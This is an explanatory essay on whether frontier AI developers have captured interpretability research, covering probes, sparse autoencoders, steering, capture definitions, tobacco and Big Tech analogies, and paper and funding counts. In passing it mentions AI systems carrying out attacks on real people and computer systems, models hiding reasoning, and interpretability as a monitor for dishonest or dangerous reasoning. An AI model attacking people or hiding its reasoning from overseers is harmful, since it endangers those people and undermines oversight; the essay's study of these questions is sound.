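# Industry capture in interpretability research: funding, careers and commercial benefit

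## What interpretability is and what it would mean for industry to capture it

Interpretability is research that explains how a trained AI model produces its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Instead, a developer sets up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights encode the methods the model has learned, but even the developer cannot simply read them. Mechanistic interpretability directly studies the weights and the activations, which are the internal activity that a given input produces. The term "mechanistic interpretability" also refers to a community of researchers, many of whom took up the subject because they worry about AI safety.

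Some of the best-known teams in that community work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics say these companies have captured the field. Whether they have depends on what the researchers do and what "captured" means.

### One small look inside a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer would be the same whether the model had memorized it from training or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

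To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable stand-in for part of the model. It consisted of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable idea. They then traced which features activated which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", activated the ones that push the model to write "Austin". The researchers then tested this in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does use the Texas step, although it also seems to use a memorised shortcut.

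Researchers are still far from fully understanding how a model works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, says that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort to analyse.

Three tools come up again and again in the argument about capture.

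A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one that detects personal data, for example, a researcher collects texts with and without such data, records the model's activations on each, and fits a simple formula that tells the two sets apart. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that a probe detects a correlation, so the model may carry the information without using it.

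A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. It learns by trying to rebuild the original activity from those few features, without being told in advance which concepts to look for. The rebuilt activity loses a lot of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activity reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

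Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activity while it runs, as in the California swap. More often, researchers find the direction in the model's activity that goes with some behaviour and shift the activity along it, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes.

Interpretability tools keep changing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. An auditor can read the descriptions almost like ordinary prose.

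### Two communities

Interpretability research has two lineages. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) sets out their history. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older, university lineage, so they are not quite neutral.

That older side developed in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. By 2016 its researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and in 2020 the association added an interpretability track to its main conference. These researchers were already using probes, examining single neurons and arguing about whether a correlation inside a network explained anything.

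The other line of research began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Members of the group moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from vision to language models, which the university researchers were already studying. The people who followed them often came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. Many had encountered the argument that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better might reduce it. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, became a common way to enter the field. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. A few argued against publishing at all because they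 feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

The university researchers, many of whom had not known about this, complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. A good number of them then adopted the "mechanistic" label themselves, partly for the resources that came with it. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

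Interpretability was based in universities before the companies took an interest, so there is at least a rough picture of what the field studies without corporate involvement. But the newcomers also brought a new motive, worry about catastrophic risk. If the field's questions changed after 2021, this worry could explain the change as well as corporate interest could, and the two are hard to separate because they arrived together, often in the same people.

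### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. They ask anyone who alleges capture to offer a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, to show that policy shifted away from that interest towards the industry's, and to show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

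Carpenter and Moss set such a high standard because they think scholars diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view. Later writers repeatedly quoted it as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

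Noll's warning applies well to interpretability, because nearly any knowledge about how models work is useful to the people who make them. A critic who looks for a corporate benefit in interpretability research will find one whether or not a company has distorted the research.

Two parts of the definition do not apply as well to a research field. The first is the standard for judging capture. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring how far a regulator has strayed from the purpose of the law it follows. A research field has no founding statute, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with what the field would have done if it were independent. The second is intent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest views already suit it and leaves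 them alone. Their careers prosper and their views spread without any scientist changing their mind. A company could produce the same pattern just by hiring people it finds useful, without meaning to shape the field, and a definition that required proof of intent would miss that case.

Industry capture of a research field is a state in which the field's questions, methods or conclusions serve the companies it depends on more than they would if the field were independent. Not having to show intent makes capture easier to prove under this definition, but having to compare the field with an independent version of itself makes it much harder. Overall, the standard is probably stricter than most people who use the term have in mind.

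Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced, and weak when industry pressure has reduced the regulation's benefits but not eliminated them. Weakly captured interpretability research would still benefit the public, though less than it would without capture.

Ordinary influence, collaboration and subsidy can all look like capture. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, other groups produced a flurry of follow-up work, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note. A company result redirected a lot of effort, but good results do that wherever they come from. The review by Sharkey and colleagues was a collaboration between researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and many universities, and it contains a long and fairly damning list of the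 failings of sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had done so much to popularise. Companies can also subsidise outside research by giving away something useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, all at Anthropic, released their training code and a set of trained tools for open models. This makes one line of research easier to pursue than its rivals and may well influence what outsiders work on. Whether it counts as capture depends on what they would have worked on otherwise, and on who gains from the difference.

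### How it might happen

Critics point to money, careers, and commercial or capabilities benefit.

Money here includes salaries, grants, computing power and access to models. The Dallas study needed access to the internals of a commercial model, which its researchers had because they worked for the company that made it. Outsiders need the company's permission to study such a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have given millions for mechanistic interpretability. These charities are not frontier developers, so their grants matter to industry capture only if they steer people or topics towards the companies that are.

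Career incentives can lead to industry capture even when companies give no grants. A student who hopes for a job at a frontier developer has good reason to learn that company's methods and work on problems its staff find interesting, without the company asking. Doing so builds career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that help with later jobs. If enough students reason this way, the field shifts toward those methods and problems.

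The charge of commercial or capabilities benefit is that interpretability tools earn companies money or help them build stronger models. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals both monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning and improving how models train and run. The same knowledge can serve both goals. For example, a probe that detects personal data in a conversation protects the user whose data it is, and may also save the company the cost of a bigger filter. Funding and careers are ways a company could steer the field, and commercial or capabilities benefit is what it would gain by doing so.

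### A test for capture

A claim that industry has captured interpretability has to establish three things:

- **Dependence:** the field, or a large part of it, relies on the companies for something it could not easily replace.
- **Change:** researchers study different questions, use different methods or reach different conclusions because of that reliance.
- **Benefit:** the companies gain from the difference.

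Change and benefit both rest on a comparison with what an independent field would have done. A critic can show dependence without one.

Dependence and commercial benefit are not enough for capture, as an invented case shows. Suppose three companies make all of a country's lift cable and pay for nine-tenths of the research on how cable wears out. Their money goes into a common fund, university engineers decide who gets it, and the researchers publish without asking permission. Over ten years they find that the cheapest cable frays sooner than its makers had advertised, and the safety authorities double the number of inspections. In a neighbouring country, where the government pays for all such research, researchers ask much the same questions and get much the same answers. The first country's researchers depend almost entirely on the companies, and most of their laboratories would close without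 the fund. The companies benefit because the research helps them make better cable. But this is not capture, because their money has not changed what anyone studies or concludes.

If the companies then pick the projects, grants for work on cheap cable are no longer renewed, and young researchers move into the study of lubricants. This is capture, even though every paper is still correct and total funding is unchanged. Nobody would notice it without comparing the research with what is done across the border.

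Interpretability has only rough comparison groups for judging industry's influence, such as university work from before 2021 and today's researchers with no company ties. Each group also differs from the company teams in ways other than industry involvement.

Two company interpretability teams recently changed what they study, and capture explains the change about as well as a sensible reading of the evidence does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar turn at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work at once or within about 18 months. Capture could explain this, since both teams depend on their employers for everything, and a company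 plausibly gets more from a tool that catches a misbehaving model next year than from a complete theory of neural networks. But Lindsey's reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that AI systems have carried out attacks on real people and computer systems. Those reasons would matter to a university group too.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the test. Funding records and surveys of where people go to work help measure dependence. They can show that a laboratory would close without a company's money, but not that the money changes which questions it studies. Counts of papers and authors show how much of the field is inside companies, and sorting the papers by topic can also show that the topics changed, but not why. Comparisons between company research and outside research come closest to measuring change, but they are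 vulnerable to selection effects. If companies hire people who already cared about a topic, the two groups will differ even where employment changed nobody's mind.

Evidence about commercial benefit includes measured tests of products and case histories of interpretability findings that were used to improve models. The benefit is measured against the next best tool, since a probe that saves a company money compared with doing nothing may save it very little compared with an ordinary text filter. Arguments from other industries don't directly address any part of the test, but they give some idea of how often companies in a similar position have distorted research and where to look for signs of it.

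## The argument from tobacco and Big Tech, and how far it carries over

Critics who say technology companies distort AI research often start by comparing them to tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) make this comparison in detail in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. In 1954, when scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer and demand for cigarettes was falling, the big American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council. By 1986 it had given more than $130 million to outside scientists, who had published nearly 2,600 papers.

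Much of that research was sound, but the council's choice of what to fund was a problem. Lawyers usually made the decisions, and they rejected any proposal that accepted that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Otherwise, they funded basic research on cancer, which was respectable science and did not threaten sales. The industry later used this funding as evidence of its good character. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

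Put generally, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Companies supply money, jobs, data or computing power to the people who study their products.
2. Those people come to rely on it.
3. As a result, questions that could hurt the companies get less study, or the answers don't get published.
4. The companies then cite the research as independent evidence in their favour.

Historians can document all four for tobacco because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal files public. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they have no such files for technology companies and cannot prove intent. They think the money biases research anyway, because academics who spend years around a company's people tend to adopt the company's view of the problem.

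Some parallels between Big Tech and the tobacco industry are suggestive. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to Big Tech. The exception was a workshop on financial services, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks.

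### The faculty audit

Abdalla and Abdalla also counted how many academics had received industry funding. They searched the websites of all 267 people with tenure-track research posts in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards, at any point in their careers, from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For 118 of the 267, they found too little information to tell. The last column of the table below gives the share with such funding if none of the unknown people had it, and the share if all of them did.

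| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Faculty who work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Faculty with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Abdalla and Abdalla present the 58% figure for ethics researchers as a warning that companies can decide what AI ethicists work on. But the figure for AI faculty as a whole is also 58%, so companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general, without singling out those who might criticise them.

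When Abdalla and Abdalla added PhD funding, internships and past jobs, the figure for ethics researchers rose to 32 of the 33 known cases, or 97%. This measure is very loose, because one summer internship is enough to count. Mohamed Abdalla would count too, since he once interned at Google.

The audit is strong evidence that by 2020 many AI academics at four elite universities had received company money. It does not report what share of anyone's budget that money made up. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers went on to write, which would test whether the money changed anything.

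### Dependence without a grant

A researcher can depend on a company without taking its money. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from scientific breakthroughs. A few companies hold both, so anyone who wants to study modern AI needs one or the other from them. Whittaker compares these companies to the US military in the Cold War, which shaped what universities studied and punished academics who dissented. In one way, this comparison fits AI better than the tobacco one, because the military presumably wanted the research it paid for to succeed.

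This dependence has grown as models have become larger. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) notes that in 2012 graduate students could assemble the hardware for AlexNet, an image model that outperformed models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article by the journalist Celia Ford in Transformer.

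Others have since restated Whittaker's argument. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the industry that regulation would affect also controls the data scientists need to judge whether regulation is warranted. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea to research on how people use computers and calls it "technological capture", but the paper is conceptual and doesn't try to measure anything. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone.

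Interpretability is probably less exposed to this than most AI research. Looking inside a model takes far less computing power than training it, and anyone can download a model whose developer has released the weights. However, outsiders lack access to the weights of the strongest commercial models. Ford quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees told Ford that they have little more access than academics.

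### An audit that the company paid for

The fullest case study of corporate influence on a single paper comes from a neighbouring field. In 2021, FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published an audit of a hiring tool made by the company Pymetrics. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines how the audit came about.

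Pymetrics paid the university researchers, let them see its source code and chose the criteria they would check. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The main criterion was a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, which requires the tool to select applicants from every group at a rate at least four-fifths of that for the most successful group. The tool passed, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited".

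The researchers disclosed all of this and reported that the company had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that a fully independent audit might have reached the same conclusion, but they object that the paper would probably never have appeared if the tool had failed. They may well be right, but nobody can check, because the conference proceedings include only the audits that companies were happy to have published.

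The Pymetrics case also shows why Whittaker's point about access matters. Outsiders needed the company's permission to examine the source code, and that permission covered only a narrow set of questions. An academic who wants to study the internals of a commercial language model has to make a similar agreement with the company that owns it.

### The charge against philanthropists

Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors rather than companies, and critics apply a version of the argument to them too. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how people from effective altruism, longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through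 web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, chooses a career by the community's standards, goes to work on language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

Donors speeded this up. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many organisations and projects that spread these ideas. The exchange then went bankrupt and the fund closed, yet Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving. It evidently did not depend on that one donor, although it had others.

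The paper explains how a group of people came to think alike, not what they would have studied with other funders, and its account would hold even if no company benefited. To argue that companies do benefit, a critic needs a link between the donors and the frontier developers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has alleged one. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership "and associated grantmakers". Ford reports this in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety.

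If Hendrycks is right, philanthropic money has spread Anthropic's research preferences to the wider field. But the donors and Anthropic's founders come from overlapping circles and worry about the same dangers, so they could easily have settled on interpretability independently. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check when the grants started and what reasons the grantmakers gave at the time.

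Some readers disputed the critique in their comments on the Transformer article. One thought most of it was a few years out of date, since programmes that once recruited mainly from effective altruism now recruit more widely. The same reader added that safety research takes place in government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities as well as at frontier developers. Another pointed to £15 million in grants connected with the UK's AI Security Institute. The point about government money is stronger than the one about the range of organisations, because different kinds of organisation can still depend on the same donor.

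### The charge against interpretability

Sharkey and colleagues apply the critique to their own field. In their review, they credit industry with significantly advancing interpretability, but warn that companies, compared with academia, publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may not be very transparent. They also warn that interpretability could serve corporate interests at the expense of safety.

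The review's sentence about selective publication is weaker than a confession, even though the review's authors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The sentence gives no example or citation, and the review states that its views are not necessarily those of any individual author. The funding is also a little awkward, because it came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and Abdalla and Abdalla had named Schmidt's giving to academics as one of their worries.

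There is some evidence of selective publication elsewhere. Ford reports that from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. One anonymous former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed drafts for unflattering implications, and said people avoided projects they didn't expect to be cleared. This is uncomfortably close to what the tobacco lawyers did, but it is one person's memory of one company, and it concerns research there in general, not interpretability specifically.

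The clearest attempt to use interpretability for commercial ends came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, its submission to a 2023 inquiry by a UK House of Lords committee, the firm warned that overbearing regulation could hand leadership in AI to China. Safety advocates often argue for regulation on the grounds that AI models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions. The firm replied, as Sharkey and colleagues quote it, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

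This was false. Two years later, Anthropic's researchers still got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts. The firm also put the claim in a letter to President Biden. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the letter, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded that the claim was wrong.

It is hard to say whether the claim did any harm. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities, which is roughly what an investor would want. But the committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. Neither conclusion obviously depends on the black box having been solved.

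The episode fits only the last claim in the chain, that companies cite research in their own favour. Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated what researchers had found without needing to capture any of them, and it could have done the same with results from a university.

### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about a harm they had already accepted in private. The companies and donors who fund interpretability say they want to find faults in models, and they have practical reasons to mean it, since a developer would rather find a dangerous flaw before its customers do.

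Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the analogy is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is easier to point to a death from smoking than to show what an algorithm did to society. They kept the comparison partly because early readers had been defensive, and mentioning tobacco gave those readers a bad gut feeling that made them take conflicts of interest seriously. The comparison may be persuasive, but that reaction is not evidence that the two industries behave alike.

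Ford makes a different accusation, "safety-washing". AI companies' leaders say loudly that their products could be dangerous, then offer their safety research as the reason to trust them to go on building. One of the Transformer commenters, who runs an AI safety programme, says that Chris Olah's circle, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, did this by promoting interpretability as an answer to the problem of inscrutable models while their colleagues made the problem worse by building bigger ones.

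On this theory, a company gains when interpretability looks promising, so we would expect its researchers to exaggerate their successes and keep quiet about their failures. The record does not fit this very well. Google DeepMind's team publicly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and staff of both big companies put their names to a long list of problems with sparse autoencoders. But a company loses little by admitting that a research method disappoints. A harder test is whether it would publish an interpretability result that reflected badly on a model it was selling.

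Drug trials are a better guide than tobacco. A drug company usually wants to know whether its drug works, because a bad one leads to recalls and lawsuits. Yet reviews of the medical literature, summarised by Young and colleagues, find that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. The methods are often rigorous, and the bias comes from choices about what to publish and how to interpret it. At two medical societies' annual meetings, every industry-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor. So sincerely wanting to find faults does not protect much against bias, at least where the company decides which results are published.

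Tobacco companies paid for respectable research that didn't threaten their business, and AI companies may be doing the same. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that corporate AI research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, and gives less attention to problems such as bias once people are using them. Most interpretability research falls on the pre-release side. A critic could compare it to tobacco-funded basic cancer research, as good science that keeps clever people away from the harms of products already on sale. But someone who mainly fears catastrophe from future models would choose the same topics without industry money, so the pattern alone can't show whether industry funding explains the choice.

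Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study a technology's effects on society to be financially independent of industry, but they think industry funding is probably acceptable for technical problems. Interpretability includes both kinds of work. Working out how a model does addition is a technical problem, but using evidence from a model's internals to tell a regulator that it is safe to release is much closer to the Pymetrics audit.

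### What the money buys

The natural reply is that company money gets more research done, including new kinds of research that nobody else could do. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, criticises the companies but grants that they pay for work that would not otherwise happen, train PhD students through internships, and make possible some studies that only a company could support. The Dallas study, for example, needed a company's support. Other researchers also make heavy use of the results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by Big Tech tend to be cited more.

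The same study finds that these papers are more insular and cite recent work more heavily, so some of their extra citations may come from within the same circle. Companies may also pick researchers who were already doing well. In any case, citations measure attention, and a field could be both very productive and captured, since the tobacco council's 2,600 papers included plenty of good science.

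Kirkham's deeper worry is that a company can withdraw its support. An academic who needs a company's data for the next paper has a reason to be polite about the company in this one, even if nobody there has asked. Kirkham raises the possibility of universities refusing money from some technology companies, as many do with tobacco firms. The main proposal, which is milder, is that universities would keep accepting company grants but charge a heavy overhead on them, and spend the proceeds on other academics' research unconnected to industry.

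## What counts of papers and authors show

The simplest way to measure industry's place in AI research is to count the papers its staff write. Several groups have done this and agree that industry's share rose quickly in the late 2010s. Their estimates of the share it reached range from about a tenth to more than two-fifths, mostly because they define an industry paper differently.

### The rise up to 2022

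The best-known figures come from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises the article as finding that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, which gives them more influence over papers, models and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The three researchers repeated their main figures in a follow-up, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*.

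| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs' first jobs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences (at least one industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with universities) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies took over building large models, but their share of papers grew much less. In 2020, 62% of the conference papers had no industry author, so academics were still writing most of them.

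Thompson's project at MIT takes grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, among others, but in this case the funding did not stop researchers from warning about company influence.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) studied only language research, the field in which the older kind of interpretability developed. They used software to match the employers listed on 78,187 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, against a list of the 100 largest publicly traded technology companies. The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. This is a low estimate because the list leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

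They also searched for the CVs of 681 people who had published at ACL 2022, the field's flagship conference. Among professors with enough information online, 66% had received industry money at some point, which is in line with the Grey Hoodie audit. The figure was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. The gap was smaller among students, with 81% of those in the United States and 65% of those in Europe having held a company internship or scholarship. This could mean that younger Europeans are coming to depend on industry as Americans already do, but the data cover one conference in one year, and people with more company ties may be more or less likely to put their CVs online.

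### Reliance on what companies make

A researcher who has never worked for a company may still depend on company models to publish. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this dependence in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* by reading 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, another leading language conference. They recorded who had produced the datasets each paper used, the pre-trained models it built on and the previous best scores it tried to beat.

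Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies made nearly all of those models. Most of the 2022 works that the papers relied on came from industry, although only 13.3% of that year's ACL Anthology papers had an industry author. Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers rely on industry's work at least three times as much as one would expect.

The "three times" figure is probably too high. The 13.3% comes from an automatic match against 100 big companies, while Aitken and colleagues labelled works by hand and counted any for-profit employer. Their method classed 44% of the EMNLP papers as industry papers, which is also more than three times 13.3%, so much of the gap could come from the different definitions. The finding that 87 papers in 100 needed a pre-trained model does not have this problem and is stronger evidence of dependence.

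This sort of dependence is partly inherent in interpretability research, because researchers who want to know how language models work have to study existing ones, and companies made most of them. But a company can't easily take back a model once a researcher has downloaded it, so that researcher depends on the company much less than one who needs its permission for every experiment.

Aitken and colleagues also sorted the papers by type. They put 17 under "Interpretability & Analysis", a broad group that covers any paper dissecting an existing method. Eleven came from academia (22% of the academic papers), five from industry (11% of the industry papers) and one from a nonprofit. They note that this kind of work needs little computing power, which would explain why academics favour it. With only 17 papers, though, the difference could easily be chance.

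### What has changed since

Companies now build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities produced one on their own. The list is hand-picked, so it covers the models that attract attention rather than all models. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code.

By contrast, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) followed five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences to identify their funders. The share that companies helped to fund also rose and then fell, from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because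 authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder.

This decline does not show that companies are losing influence, because they may have stopped sending their best work to conferences. OpenAI and Meta, for example, announced GPT-4 and LLaMA in technical reports that they put online themselves. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that what companies still submit may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which used the employers listed on conference papers, found that joint papers by companies and universities have grown since 2017 and 2018, both in number and as a share of the total. If both trends are real, papers written entirely inside companies must have fallen fastest.

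The evidence on where new AI PhDs go is less clear. According to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, 70.7% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2022 and 20.0% into academia. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new PhDs took jobs in academia. "The new PhDs" could mean all of them or only the additional ones, which would be a much smaller shift toward academia.

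Company research still gets more citations per paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* gives a median of 86 citations for industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports earlier work that found papers involving companies got about twice as many citations as others. Universities make up for this by publishing more, and *The New Gravity* reports that academia was still the leading source of highly cited AI research in 2025.

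The same citation study found that industry-funded papers tended to cite one another and to cite recent work, but both effects are too small to be much evidence of capture. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, and this tendency to cite similarly funded work was even stronger among papers with other funding or none. Works cited by industry-funded papers were on average 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers.

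### Interpretability at three companies

None of these studies singles out mechanistic interpretability. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) come closest in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found by research approach.

The largest group, with 31 papers, was about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models. Mechanistic interpretability came second with 19 papers, or 24% of the total. Another 10 papers were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing them for dangerous properties. The other 11 were spread over five smaller topics.

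How they chose and sorted the papers affects what the 24% means. A paper had to be about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It also had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of the companies. A paper led by a university student with three Anthropic co-authors would count only if Anthropic had put it on its website.

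Each paper went into the one category that fitted best, even if it belonged in several. This probably makes interpretability look smaller than it was. For instance, Delaney and colleagues have a separate category, "honest AI", which includes methods that read a model's internal activity to check whether it is being honest.

The count leaves out unpublished work. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private, because publishing it may help competitors or teach attackers how to get round a defence. Delaney and colleagues think mechanistic interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on robustness is safer kept secret. If they are right, interpretability probably makes up a larger share of the companies' papers than of their actual safety research.

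### What companies stand to gain

Papers show only part of what companies do, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might improve a company's reputation, its position under regulation and the usefulness of its products.

They expect interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, who mostly won't notice it. Skilled engineers and researchers will notice, so impressive results help with hiring.

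Regulation could give companies a reason to want either faster or slower progress in interpretability. Several governments are considering rules that would require AI systems to explain certain decisions, and a company that understood its models better than its rivals understood theirs would have an advantage under them. But progress in interpretability might also bring the rules in sooner, since it makes little sense to require explanations that nobody can produce. A company that dislikes regulation might therefore prefer the research to go slowly.

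A company that understands its models should find it easier to improve them. Delaney and colleagues call this benefit indirect, because nobody can predict which improvements will follow, but they think it could be significant.

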